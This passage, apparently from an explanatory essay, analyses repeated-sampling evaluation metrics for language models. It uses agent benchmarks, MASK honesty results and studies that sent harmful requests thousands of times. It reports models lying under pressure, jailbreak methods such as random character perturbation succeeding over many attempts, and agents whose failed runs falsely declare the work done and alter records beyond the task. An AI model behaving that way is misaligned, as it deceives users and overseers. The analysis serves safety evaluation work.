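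The table gives counts because the published pass^20 scores aren't quite comparable. The researchers raised each task's success rate to the twentieth power, since the exact estimator gives zero to any task with fewer than k successes and so can't separate models on hard tasks. Under their method, a task solved in 19 of 20 runs scores 0.36. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* explains that this increases the overall score. Kimi-K3's published score is 17.6%, although it solved only 13.4% of tasks in every run. Claude Opus 5's published score of 47.5% equals the share of tasks it solved in every run, so it apparently wasn't increased in this way.

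The extra successes that appear only with retries are often not very useful, because someone has to notice that the first attempt failed. The Thinkingbox researchers examined 79,853 failed runs from 12 models and found that 85% ended cleanly, with a final message that declared the work done and asked no further question. In 81% the agent had also made some change to the records. A customer who read only the last message would usually have no reason to ask for another attempt.

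Thinkingbox restores the database before every run, but at a real company a second attempt would start with the records as the first attempt had left them. In 43% of the failed runs, the checks found changes that the task hadn't called for. Pass@20 on these tasks is therefore best read as a sign that the model can find a correct solution, and it gives little information about what a business would get by letting the agent retry.

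Pass^20 misses some failures too. For 477 of the 507 tasks, the checks cover only the records, so an agent can make the right change, describe it wrongly to the customer and still pass. The simulated customers are also cooperative and never change their minds.

### Training that helps one score and not the other

The same researchers tried to improve Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open-weight model from Alibaba, with reinforcement learning. The model attempted each training task eight times, automatic checks marked each run as a success or a failure, and the training made the choices in the successful runs more likely. On 507 test tasks that were not in the training set, the share of successful runs rose from 51.7% to 60.8%.

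*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, a November 2026 paper by two of the benchmark's authors, reanalysed the results. The fine-tuned model's gain over the original was no longer statistically significant at pass@5 and had almost disappeared at pass@20, but pass^5 and pass^20 were both higher after training. The paper's interpretation is that training mainly made the model more dependable on tasks it could already solve sometimes.

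A gain of nine percentage points can affect the other scores in completely different ways, depending on where it falls:

| Success probability on one task | pass@20 | pass^20 |
|---|---|---|
| from 0 to 0.09 | from 0% to 85% | stays near 0% |
| from 0.50 to 0.59 | stays near 100% | stays near 0% |
| from 0.90 to 0.99 | stays near 100% | from 12% to 82% |

Pass@20 responds almost entirely to tasks that the model hardly ever solves, because it already reaches 99% when the success probability is 0.2. Pass^20 responds to tasks that the model nearly always solves. If a task's success probability is in the middle of the range, it can rise a great deal with almost no effect on either score. The original Qwen model had solved 453 of the 507 tasks at least once, so even completely successful training could have raised pass@20 by at most 11 points.

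The researchers' choice of training tasks probably contributed too. They left out tasks that the original model seemed to solve less than 8% of the time. A practical reason for this is that eight failures in a row contain no successful run to learn from. But the model therefore got little practice on the kind of task that would have raised pass@20, and a different selection might have produced a different result.

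The unchanged total also hides gains and losses on individual tasks. Of the 54 tasks the original model never solved, the fine-tuned model solved 19 at least once and never solved the other 35. As pass@20 hardly changed, the fine-tuned model probably never solved a similar number of tasks that the original had solved at least once. Some of this will be luck, because a task with a 3% success probability has a slightly better than even chance of showing no success in 20 runs. Over all 507 tasks, the success rate rose on 291, fell on 126 and stayed the same on 90.

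A tester who follows only the best-of-k score can miss a change that matters to an attacker. Suppose further training raises a model's chance of completing a cyberattack from 20% to 80% per attempt. Pass@20 rises only from 98.8% to nearly 100%, while the average number of attempts per success falls from 5 to 1.25. Pass@k also describes only the current model. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* notes that it neither predicts nor limits what the model could do after more training, so a later version may succeed at a task even if the current model's pass@20 is zero.

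## What the gap between one run and ten runs says

A model's average failure rate doesn't determine its fail@10. Suppose two models both fail on 30% of single runs over a large set of prompts. The first fails 30% of the time on every prompt. Ten runs of any prompt contain at least one failure with probability 1 − 0.7^10, so its fail@10 is 97%. The second always fails on 30% of the prompts and never on the others. Its fail@10 is 30%, because repeating a prompt gives the same result.

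These two models are the extremes. If the average failure probability is m and the runs are independent, fail@k is between m and 1 − (1 − m)^k. Where a model falls in that range depends on how much its failure probability varies across prompts. An extra run raises the score only if it fails on a prompt that has had no failure so far. If a model's failures mostly come from a few prompts, the first run will already have caught most of those prompts, and the other nine will raise the score only a little.

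The gap also depends on the temperature. At temperature zero it would disappear, because every model would behave like the second one.

### MASK's results for 29 models

The honesty benchmark MASK is useful for studying this effect because it reports both scores for 29 models. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the results are weak evidence about current systems. The table shows seven of them. The third column is what fail@10 would be if the model had the same probability of lying on every prompt. The last column is the average number of lies per prompt in ten runs, counting only prompts with at least one lie. It equals ten times the one-run rate divided by the ten-run rate.

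| Model | Lies, one run | Lies, ten runs | Ten runs if all prompts were alike | Lies per ten runs on prompts with any |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.4% | 44.7% | 98% | 7.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6% | 42.1% | 95% | 6.3 |
| Grok 2 | 63.0% | 71.2% | over 99.9% | 8.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43.5% | 64.3% | 99.7% | 6.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.9% | 58.8% | 99.7% | 7.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.1% | 35.8% | 75% | 3.7 |
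| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 26.9% | 57.7% | 96% | 4.7 |

All seven are far below the figures in the third column. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied at least once on 42.1% of prompts, and on those prompts it lied in more than six runs out of ten on average. If it had been equally likely to lie on every prompt, it would have lied at least once on 95% of them, usually only two or three times. Whether it lies therefore depends heavily on the prompt, and running each prompt once reveals well over half of the prompts that ten runs reveal.

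Grok 2's gap of 8.2 points is the smallest of all 29, partly because its one-run rate was already high. It lied on 63% of prompts at the first attempt, so its rate could rise by at most 37 points. On about 22% of the remaining prompts, it would lie at least once in nine more runs. The corresponding figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is 21%, although its gap is almost twice as large. So the gap in percentage points is a poor way to compare the consistency of two models with very different one-run rates.

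### When two models change places

The lying rate rises more for some models than for others between one run and ten, so the model that lies less on a single run can lie more over ten. Llama 3.3 70B lied slightly more often than Llama 3.1 70B on one run (44.9% against 43.5%) but less often over ten (58.8% against 64.3%). The one-run difference is small enough to be chance, so the two models might be equally likely to lie on a single run and differ only over ten.

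The ranking reverses more clearly for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2.5 1.5B, a very small model from Alibaba. On one run, Claude lied on 33.4% of prompts and Qwen on 26.9%. Over ten runs, Claude's rate was 13 points lower than Qwen's. With 1,500 examples, chance alone is unlikely to produce either difference.

Attacks can change places too. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, tested jailbreaks on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini with 159 harmful requests. One method, ADV-LLM, uses a language model trained to write text that gets a request past a refusal. Another simply changes letters and capitalisation at random. ADV-LLM succeeded more often on the first attempt, but by 15 attempts the random changes were ahead. After 1,000 attempts they had worked on 92.6% of the requests, compared with 75.2% for ADV-LLM.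 (Both methods produce a new version of the prompt each time, so the failure probability here belongs to a request and a method together.)

The one-run rate is the better guide to how many customers will get a false answer, and the ten-run rate is the better guide to what someone who keeps asking will get, so neither order is correct in general.

### Newer models have only one-run scores

Nobody appears to have published ten-run MASK results for newer models. Scale Labs' *MASK*, a public leaderboard based on the benchmark's private examples, runs each pressure prompt once. Inspect Evals' *MASK*, a version for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, lets users choose how many times to repeat the pressure prompt, but the default is one run, and its published results for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 use that default. According to *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*,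 a blog post that previews new results for seven models, few models released since the original paper have published MASK scores.

A single-run score is consistent with a wide range of ten-run scores. Claude Sonnet 4 in its thinking mode has an honesty score of 95.3% on the Scale Labs leaderboard, so it lied on about 4.7% of single runs. Its ten-run rate could be anywhere from 4.7% to 38%. It would be 4.7% if the model always lied on a few prompts and never on the rest, and 38% if it had the same small chance of lying on every prompt.

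The same problem affects attempts to make models more honest. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tested three methods of changing a model's internal activations while it writes to encourage honest answers. The best one raised Llama 3.3 70B's one-run honesty score on MASK from 53.6% to 81.2%. The model may have stopped lying on many prompts, or it may still lie on nearly all of the same prompts, but less often. A ten-run test would help to distinguish the two.

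### Prompts that can't count as lies

Part of the spread comes from MASK's rules. If a model has no consistent belief, nothing it says under pressure counts as a lie, so its failure probability on that example is zero, however much its answers vary.

This matters most for small models. Over ten runs, Llama 3.2 1B lied on 35.8% of examples and was honest on 4.3%. The other 59.9% were either evasions or cases without a belief, and the published table doesn't separate them. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the same remainder was 19.7%. Suppose that all of these were cases without a belief, which is the most extreme possibility. Leaving them out gives the following rates for the examples on which a lie was possible:

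| Model | Lies, one run | Lies, ten runs | Ten runs if all these prompts were alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33% | 52% | 98% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 33% | 89% | 98% |

On this reading, the two models lie equally often on a single run, but for different reasons. Llama 3.2 1B is close to the first invented model, which has the same chance of failing on every example, so its lies look more like random variation than a response to particular kinds of pressure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chance of lying still varies widely between examples, in a way that missing beliefs can't explain. The true figures for the Llama model are probably less extreme, since some of the 59.9% must be evasions, but its original gap of 22.7 points can't be interpreted without knowing how many examples could have produced a lie.

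### A Beta distribution for the spread

To estimate fail@k for a k that nobody has tested, one needs some assumption about how the failure probabilities vary. Feng and colleagues use a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. It has two positive parameters, α and β, and the relative frequency of prompts with failure probability p is proportional to

p^(α − 1) × (1 − p)^(β − 1)

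The average failure probability is α / (α + β). Many prompts have failure probabilities close to 0 if α is below 1, and many have probabilities close to 1 if β is below 1. When both parameters are small, most prompts have probabilities near 0 or 1, as in the second invented model. When both are large, the probabilities cluster around the average, as in the first.

The formula for fail@k follows from considering one run at a time. The chance that the first run on a randomly chosen prompt is safe is β / (α + β). A safe run is some evidence that the prompt has a low failure probability. Bayes' rule takes account of this by multiplying the curve by 1 − p, the probability of a safe run, and rescaling it. That adds one to the exponent of (1 − p), so the result is another Beta distribution, with β + 1 in place of β. After j safe runs, the chance that the next one is safe too is therefore (β + j)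 / (α + β + j). Multiplying these chances gives the probability that all k runs are safe, and subtracting that from 1 gives

fail@k = 1 − [β / (α + β)] × [(β + 1) / (α + β + 1)] × … × [(β + k − 1) / (α + β + k − 1)]

Feng and colleagues write the same product more compactly with the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. They also show that for large k, the share of prompts with no failure shrinks roughly in proportion to k^(−α), so the score rises faster with more runs when α is larger.

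For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the published average of 26.6% and fail@10 of 42.1% determine the two parameters of the beta distribution, α ≈ 0.097 and β ≈ 0.269. Both are well below 1, so the probabilities of lying cluster near 0 and 1. In this distribution, about 61% of prompts have a probability below 10%, and 15% have one above 90%.

The extra runs add so little because, in the product, the chance of a lie falls with each safe run. It is 26.6% on the first run, 7% on the second if the first was safe, and about 1% on the tenth if the first nine were safe. At k = 100, the formula predicts that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would lie at least once on 54% of prompts. Each tenfold increase in runs reduces the share of prompts still free of lies by about a fifth.

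The same method gives α ≈ 0.27 and β ≈ 0.74 for Qwen2.5 1.5B, and a prediction of 77% at k = 100. Its one-run rate is almost the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but its α is nearly three times as large.

### Other spreads that fit just as well

The Beta distribution matches both of Claude's numbers exactly, but it has two adjustable parameters, so the match isn't evidence that it is right. Other distributions match them too. Suppose Claude 3.7 Sonnet had no chance of lying on 57.9% of the prompts and lied about 63% of the time on each of the other 42.1%. Its one-run rate would be about 26.6%. Ten runs would produce a lie on practically every prompt where one was possible, so the ten-run rate would be 42.1%, and more runs would not raise it.

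The opposite error is also possible. If the model always lied on 24.6% of prompts and lied 2.6% of the time on all the others, it would again have the same two scores, but a hundred runs would produce a lie on almost every prompt.

| Assumed spread | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 10 | k = 100 | Prompts with ten lies in ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta distribution | 26.6% | 34.6% | 42.1% | 54% | 13% |
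| 57.9% never lie, the rest lie 63% of the time | 26.6% | 40.0% | 42.1% | 42% | 0.4% |
| 24.6% always lie, the rest lie 2.6% of the time | 26.6% | 30.4% | 42.1% | 95% | 25% |

If runs are independent, the two published scores are compatible with a fail@100 as low as 42% or as high as 95%. The scores alone therefore barely constrain fail@100, and the prediction of 54% comes largely from the choice of a Beta distribution.

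Neither extreme case is very plausible, because real prompts differ too much for more than half of them to share exactly the same failure probability. It is much more plausible that some prompts can't produce a lie, and MASK's treatment of missing beliefs guarantees this for any model that lacks a consistent belief on some examples. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, missing beliefs could account for at most 19.7% of examples. Even at that maximum, if the other examples followed a Beta distribution, the prediction at k = 100 would fall only from 54% to 53%. It would fall much further only if the model also had no chance of lying on many prompts where it does have a belief.

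The distinction matters more as the number of runs grows. Under a Beta distribution, no prompt has a failure probability of exactly zero, so fail@k approaches 100%, though perhaps slowly. If some prompts can never fail, fail@k levels off below 100%. For a jailbreak, this determines whether the model will always refuse a request or will eventually answer it if someone tries enough times.

Counting the prompts that produced ten lies in ten runs would be a much better test of the three assumptions than a third score. As the last column of the table shows, the assumptions give very different numbers for this count. MASK already needed ten runs per prompt to calculate its ten-run score. If it had published the number of lies per prompt, readers could at least have ruled out the two extremes.

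Feng and colleagues fit their Beta distribution to counts of this kind by finding the α and β that make the observed counts most probable. Dividing each count by the number of runs and fitting a curve to the fractions would be simpler, but it would treat a prompt with no failures in ten runs as if its failure probability were known to be zero. In a simulation with 159 prompts and a known distribution (α = 0.4, β = 4), their method gave clearly better estimates with ten runs per prompt than with five. With 50 runs, the estimates were nearly as good as with 1,000.

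That simulation drew its prompts from a Beta distribution, so it shows how well the method works when the assumption is true. The fitted values are also specific to one set of prompts, one judge and, for jailbreaks, one attack method. Feng and colleagues warn that choosing different prompts may change both parameters and every prediction based on them.

Ten runs can hardly distinguish a prompt that never fails from one that fails once in a thousand runs on average, even with the full counts. Many prompts that fail this rarely would barely change fail@10, but each would have a 63% chance of failing at least once in a thousand runs.

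## Experiments that found failures only by repeating the prompt

It takes thousands of runs to distinguish a request that never gets a harmful answer from one that gets a harmful answer once in a thousand runs. Angell and colleagues sent each of 313 harmful requests 10,000 times to each of five small open-weight models, collecting more than three million responses per model. The requests contain no jailbreaks and come from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of questions that models ought to refuse, such as how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their banking details.

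StrongREJECT has its own judge, a small language model that its creators trained to rate how much a response would help someone with bad intentions. It scores responses from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and Angell and colleagues counted 0.75 or more as harmful. One response that scored 0.75 said that making a fake passport is illegal but then began to list the general steps.

For comparison, they collected one greedy response to each request. In a separate test, they ran 100 of the requests 100 times each, presumably also at temperature 1. The table gives the share of requests that got at least one harmful response.

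| Model | One greedy response | 100 runs (100 requests only) | 10,000 runs at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | not tested | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 11% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 17% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 5% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | not tested | 17.9% |

The number of requests with a harmful response rose from five to about 230 for Llama-3.1-8B and from one to 56 for Olmo-3-7B. Olmo gave no harmful responses to the other 257 requests in 10,000 runs each, which is still compatible with a failure probability of up to about 1 in 2,700 for each request.

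### How much of the rise comes from repetition

The first and last columns differ in temperature as well as in the number of runs, so part of the rise could come from the higher temperature alone. The 100-run test limits how large that part can be. One run at temperature 1 can't find harmful responses to more requests than a hundred runs do. For Llama-3.1-8B, the change of temperature therefore explains a rise from 1.6% to 11% at most, and the other 63 points come from repetition. (With only 100 requests, the 11% could plausibly be 6% or 19% on a larger set, which would not change the conclusion.)

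Nguyen and colleagues kept the temperature at 0.8 throughout. In their baseline test, Llama 2 7B gave no harmful answers to 50 plain requests, but when each request was run 100 times, half of them got at least one harmful answer, or all of them according to a cruder judge. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux et al., 2025) lists testing only with greedy decoding as a common flaw in safety research.

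A ten-run test would have found very little of what Angell and colleagues found. On average, each further run adds at most as many new requests as the run before it, so the first ten of a hundred runs find at least a tenth of what all hundred find, and at most all of it. The ten-run result is therefore between 1% and 11% for Llama-3.1-8B, between 2% and 17% for Qwen2.5-7B, and at most 5% for Phi-4. Even the upper ends of these ranges are far below the shares at 10,000 runs. Angell and colleagues think that even safety tests with a few hundred runs per prompt probably use too few.

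Of the two models that tied at 1.6%, Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful responses to more requests than Llama-3.1-8B until about 1,000 runs per request, and to fewer after that. Llama apparently has many more requests with failure probabilities between about 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, which hardly affect the results of a 100-run test but largely determine those of a 10,000-run test. Someone choosing between the two after ten or even a hundred runs per request would have picked Llama as the safer model.

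That choice might still be right for most purposes, because the 74% includes requests that fail only once in 10,000 runs. A few requests that fail much more often can easily determine the total number of harmful responses.

The judge's errors are the other reason for caution, because they add up over so many runs. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, that alone would put about 63% of requests in the last column. Olmo's result suggests that the error rate is lower. Even if all 56 of Olmo's requests were false alarms, the rate would be only about 2 in 100,000, assuming that errors are equally likely on every request. At that rate, false alarms would account for at most 18 of Llama's 74 points. But Llama's refusals are worded differently, and the judge may misclassify them more often.

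### Verdicts that change from run to run

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) used far fewer runs per prompt but more prompts. It tested 876 harmful requests from two older benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, again without jailbreaks. Each of four models answered every request 20 times, five times at each of four temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, judged whether each response refused, complied partially or complied fully. The study first appeared in December 2025, and Larsen revised it in October 2026.

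Larsen calls it a flip when the runs of one prompt don't all get the same verdict. These are the shares of prompts that flipped:

| Model | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | All 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 27.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% |

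The last column is higher partly because the verdict can change between temperatures and partly because 20 runs give more chances for a flip than five. For Llama 3.1 8B, most of the prompts that flip across the 20 runs also flip within the five runs at temperature 1.

The verdict on some prompts changes between runs even at temperature zero, partly because greedy decoding often gives different responses. Qwen 2.5 7B repeated its response exactly in all five runs for only 17.6% of prompts, and Llama 3.1 8B for 73.4%. Larsen suspects small rounding differences on the graphics processors, which can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. The judge also causes some of the changes. For each of nine Qwen prompts, all five responses were identical but the judge's verdicts differed.

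A flip is a much weaker finding than a harmful answer. Many flips are between a refusal and a partial answer, and others are on prompts where the model usually complies and occasionally refuses. If partial answers count as refusals, the average flip rate over the four models falls from 24.9% to 11.4%. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable of twelve categories, but few people would call a model dangerous for reproducing a passage from a novel on some runs and declining on others. Requests about self-harm were the most stable.

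Larsen also estimates how many attempts someone would need to get a fully compliant response. The median was two among prompts that produced at least one such response, but these make up only 13% of all combinations of prompt and model. The estimate leaves out every prompt with no compliance in 20 runs, so it would exclude nearly all requests like those that Angell and colleagues found after thousands of runs.

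### Why three runs can look sufficient

In the abstract, Larsen recommends one run for greedy decoding, three at low temperatures, more at higher ones, and ten when a test mixes several temperatures. But the conclusion gives the simpler rule of at least three runs.

The advice comes from a calculation on responses from Llama 3.1 8B, judged by a larger Llama model. For each prompt, Larsen treated the most common verdict across all 20 runs as correct, then drew smaller groups from those runs and checked how often their most common verdict matched it. A single run matched 92.5% of the time, three runs 95.1% and ten runs 97.8%. With the temperature fixed at 1 and five runs as the reference, one run matched 90.3% of the time and three runs 94.8%.

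These figures measure how well a small test identifies the model's usual behaviour. A tester who is looking for rare failures needs to know something else, and the two can differ enormously. Suppose a model either refuses or complies, and complies with some small probability:

| Chance of complying | Runs | Most common verdict is "refuses" | At least one compliance appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 90% | 10% |
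| 10% | 3 | 97% | 27% |
| 10% | 10 | 99.8% | 65% |
| 1% | 1 | 99% | 1% |
| 1% | 3 | 99.97% | 3% |
| 1% | 10 | over 99.99% | 9.6% |

As a failure gets rarer, a few runs are more likely to agree on the usual verdict but less likely to show the failure. If a model has a 1% chance of complying with a harmful request, three runs are almost perfectly "reliable" by Larsen's measure, yet they miss the failure 97% of the time. The advice is reasonable for a benchmark that reports what a model normally does, but it doesn't support using three runs, or ten, to rule out a harmful answer.

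The same confusion affects a broader claim by Luo and Gowda (2026) in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*. They tested several very small models, including Qwen2.5-0.5B, with one to five runs per prompt, and labelled the responses with simple rules about refusals and harmful content. They conclude that about three runs reveal most of the harmful behaviour observable in practice, because the fourth and fifth added little. But those runs would also add little if the remaining failures were rare. This would have happened on the requests that Angell and colleagues used, where most of the harmful responses would have appeared only after hundreds or thousands more runs.

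### Three runs against a hundred

Keita Broadwater, an independent researcher, published two papers in 2026 that compare a shallow test with a deep one on the same prompts. Both papers use OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open-weight models GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B. The shallow test runs each prompt three times at temperature zero. The deep test runs it 100 times at temperature zero, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8. Since the papers share their models, methods and author, the second does not independently confirm the first.

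The February paper, *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, uses 90 prompts from AIR-BENCH 2024, a safety benchmark, spread evenly over 18 kinds of risk. GPT-4o-mini judged the responses. In the shallow test, Gemma 3N scored 0.978 out of 1 and GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.989, so they looked about equally safe. Across 100 runs, Gemma failed 19.5% of the time and GPT-OSS-20B 7.8%. According to Broadwater, only repeated sampling could reveal this difference.

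Repetition can't explain it, though. More runs raise the share of prompts with at least one failure, but they don't change the average failure rate, except by chance; they only make the estimate of it more precise. Three runs on each of 90 prompts should therefore give roughly the same average as a hundred runs on each.

Part of the gap comes from the scoring. The shallow score gives half a point to a response that neither refuses clearly nor provides harmful content, while the deep test counts it as a complete failure. Applying the shallow scoring to the 100-run results would give about 0.88 for Gemma and 0.92 for GPT-OSS-20B, still well below the reported 0.978 and 0.989. Chance is very unlikely to produce such large differences over 270 responses, so something else must have changed between the two tests, perhaps the judging or how Broadwater combined the scores, but the paper doesn't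 explain what.

The comparison between the two models also depends heavily on the definition of a failure. These are the February paper's results for 100 runs per prompt at temperature zero:

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma's rate divided by GPT-OSS-20B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses only | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.2 |
| Harmful responses and those without a clear refusal | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
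| All of these and gibberish | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

Most of Gemma's failures are responses without a clear refusal. Under the judge's instructions, a safe or academic answer to a request with harmful intent counts as a failure unless the model explicitly declines. Most of GPT-OSS-20B's failures are gibberish, and its overall failure rate fell from about 8% at temperature zero to about 3% at 0.8. So a higher temperature doesn't always mean more failures, at least when gibberish counts as a failure.

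The better evidence for repeated sampling is that the share of prompts without any failure was lower in the deep test for all four models, since repetition should change this share. But whatever altered the averages may have affected this share too, so the size of the drop is hard to interpret.

The April paper, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, covers about 225 prompts. In its shallow test, 14.4% of responses were failures, and 81.7% of the combinations of prompt and model had no failure in three runs. All the failures came from the other 18.3%, where on average more than two of the three runs failed. This is unsurprising at temperature zero, because the model often gives the same or nearly the same response each time.

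Broadwater found that estimates of the failure probability settled after 20 to 50 runs on most prompts. This is a useful guide for prompts that fail fairly often. But if a prompt fails once in a thousand runs, 50 runs will show no failure about 95% of the time, and the estimate will look stable at zero.

### From small models to frontier models

Every model in these experiments except GPT-4o, a 2024 model, has about 20 billion parameters or fewer. Angell and colleagues tested only single questions, on models that answer without a separate reasoning stage, because longer responses and conversations would have needed too much computing power. A reasoning model might recognize partway through that it should refuse, or its reasoning might lead it to comply, and their experiment can't show which is more common.

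The basic mechanism does carry over. A model that samples at temperature 1 gives every possible next token some probability, so a harmful response is always possible in principle, but it matters whether it appears once in a thousand runs or once in a trillion. Many services also cut off the least likely tokens before sampling, which can make some of these responses impossible. Larsen disabled these cut-offs. A commercial service may also filter the model's output separately, and none of the 10,000-run results include such filters.

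The small models differ too much from one another to support a forecast for larger ones. Olmo-3-7B and Llama-3.1-8B are nearly the same size, yet after 10,000 runs, one had given a harmful response to 17.9% of requests and the other to 74.0%. Differences in training probably matter a great deal, and the leading companies now train their models against harmful requests much more intensively than they did in 2024.

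Larger commercial models do show more failures over ten or twenty-five runs than in a single run, as in MASK and the US government's agent-hijacking test. Both tests used prompts or attacks that often worked the first time, so they give little information about failures as rare as those in the 10,000-run experiment.

*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested two models released that year and reports 1,315 harmful responses from Claude Opus 4.8 and 620 from Claude Fable 5. At least four of five AI judges confirmed each one. Opus 4.8 resisted 89% of attacks from the family of methods that worked best against it. The study used several kinds of automated attack instead of repeating plain requests, so its results can't be converted into a failure probability for a fixed prompt. Successful attacks usually took only one or two steps. An attacker with such tools has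 little reason to send the same plain request 10,000 times, but a provider with millions of users may still receive it that often.

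## What the k-fold score costs in precision

A tester who has run a prompt ten times can estimate fail@3 without running it again. The ten runs contain 120 different groups of three, and the share of those groups with at least one failure estimates the chance that three fresh runs would include one. For fail@10, the ten runs form a single group, so the estimate for that prompt can only be 0 or 1.

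### Averaging over every group of k runs

Suppose c of the n runs failed. As in the earlier estimate of pass^k, C(n − c, k) of the C(n, k) possible groups contain only safe runs. This gives

estimated fail@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

If fewer than k runs were safe, every group contains a failure and the estimate is 1. For the earlier example of two failures in ten runs, the estimated fail@3 is 53%. Chen and colleagues used the same formula for Codex, with successes in place of failures.

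The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the whole test equals the true fail@k. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) gives a short proof. Any group of k independent runs of the prompt contains at least one failure with probability fail@k. Averaging over all the groups doesn't change the expected value, even though the groups overlap.

The same paper proves that no unbiased estimate of fail@k exists if n is smaller than k. The expected value of any score computed from n runs is a polynomial in p of degree at most n, while the formula for fail@k contains p^k. Estimating fail@10 from five runs per prompt therefore requires an added assumption, such as the Beta distribution that Feng and colleagues used.

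Graded answers work the same way. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sorts the grades and weights each by the probability that it is the highest in a random group of k. The worst-of-k score instead weights each grade by the probability that it is the lowest.

### How much the estimate varies

The overlap between groups determines how much the estimate varies from one test to the next. Pick two groups of k at random and suppose they share r runs. Together they contain 2k − r different runs, so both are free of failures with probability (1 − p)^(2k − r). If they shared no runs, that probability would be (1 − p)^(2k). The difference between the two is the covariance that the shared runs create. Averaging it over all possible overlaps gives the exact variance, a result that *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* derives for both pass@k and pass^k:

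variance = sum over r from 1 to k of [C(k, r) × C(n − k, k − r) / C(n, k)] × [(1 − p)^(2k − r) − (1 − p)^(2k)]

The first bracket is the probability that two random groups share exactly r runs. When n equals k, both groups contain every run, so the sum reduces to (1 − p)^k × [1 − (1 − p)^k], the variance of a single yes-or-no outcome.

A prompt that fails on 10% of runs has a true fail@10 of 65%. The table shows the standard deviation of the estimate for that prompt, in percentage points. For comparison, the last column shows the result of splitting the runs into separate groups of ten and averaging their verdicts.

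| Runs n | All possible groups of ten | Separate groups of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48 | 48 |
| 20 | 29 | 34 |
| 40 | 19 | 24 |
| 100 | 12 | 15 |

*SALT* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, notes that with eight responses per problem, pass@8 is 1 if any response is correct and 0 otherwise. To address this, it repeats the whole evaluation five times and averages the results, which corresponds to the last column. Applying the formula to all 40 responses together would give a steadier score for the same number of runs.

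MASK's P(Lie)@10 uses ten runs per prompt, so one lie gives the same score as ten. With 20 runs, one lie would give an estimate of 50%, two would give 76%, and only 11 or more would give exactly 100%.

### Counting the same run twice

A simpler formula replaces p with the measured failure rate c/n, which gives an estimated fail@k of 1 − (1 − c/n)^k. *Pass@k vs Pass^k*, a blog post for developers, gives the corresponding formula for pass^k as (c/n)^k, where c here counts successes. The published pass^20 scores for Thinkingbox also use this pass^k formula.

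This shortcut amounts to drawing k runs from the n with replacement, so the same run can appear several times in one group. Suppose a model answered correctly in 15 of 16 runs. The chance that 16 draws all miss the one wrong answer is (15/16)^16, so the shortcut gives a pass^16 of 0.36. The unbiased estimate is 0, because the only group of 16 distinct runs contains the wrong answer.

*CARM* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports bootstrapped best-of-16 and worst-of-16 scores for mathematics problems with 16 responses each. Bootstrapping normally means drawing with replacement. If it does here, a problem with 15 correct responses adds 0.36 to the worst-of-16 total, even though one response was wrong. The paper's training method led a close alternative by 2.78 points on the worst-of-16 score, averaged over three years of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. With 30 problems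 a year, that lead equals two and a half problems, so how the score treats problems with nearly all responses correct could matter.

For a single problem that a model got right 15 times out of 16, the shortcut's estimate of 0.36 is probably closer to the truth than the unbiased estimate of 0. But averaging the shortcut over many prompts does not remove its bias. For the earlier prompt with a 10% failure probability, the shortcut's typical (root-mean-square) error with ten runs is about 41 points, compared with 48 for the unbiased estimate. However, its average result is 49%, while the true fail@10 is 65%. Over 1,500 such prompts, the random part of the error shrinks to about one point for both methods, while the shortcut remains 16 points too low. With 40 runs per prompt, it is still 4 points too low.

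*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) demonstrates the bias in simulations and uses the unbiased formula for both problem-solving and jailbreaks. In safety work, the shortcut's bias always makes a model look safer than it is, because it understates fail@k, overstates pass^k, and understates pass@k in tests of dangerous capabilities.

### What the yes-or-no verdict discards

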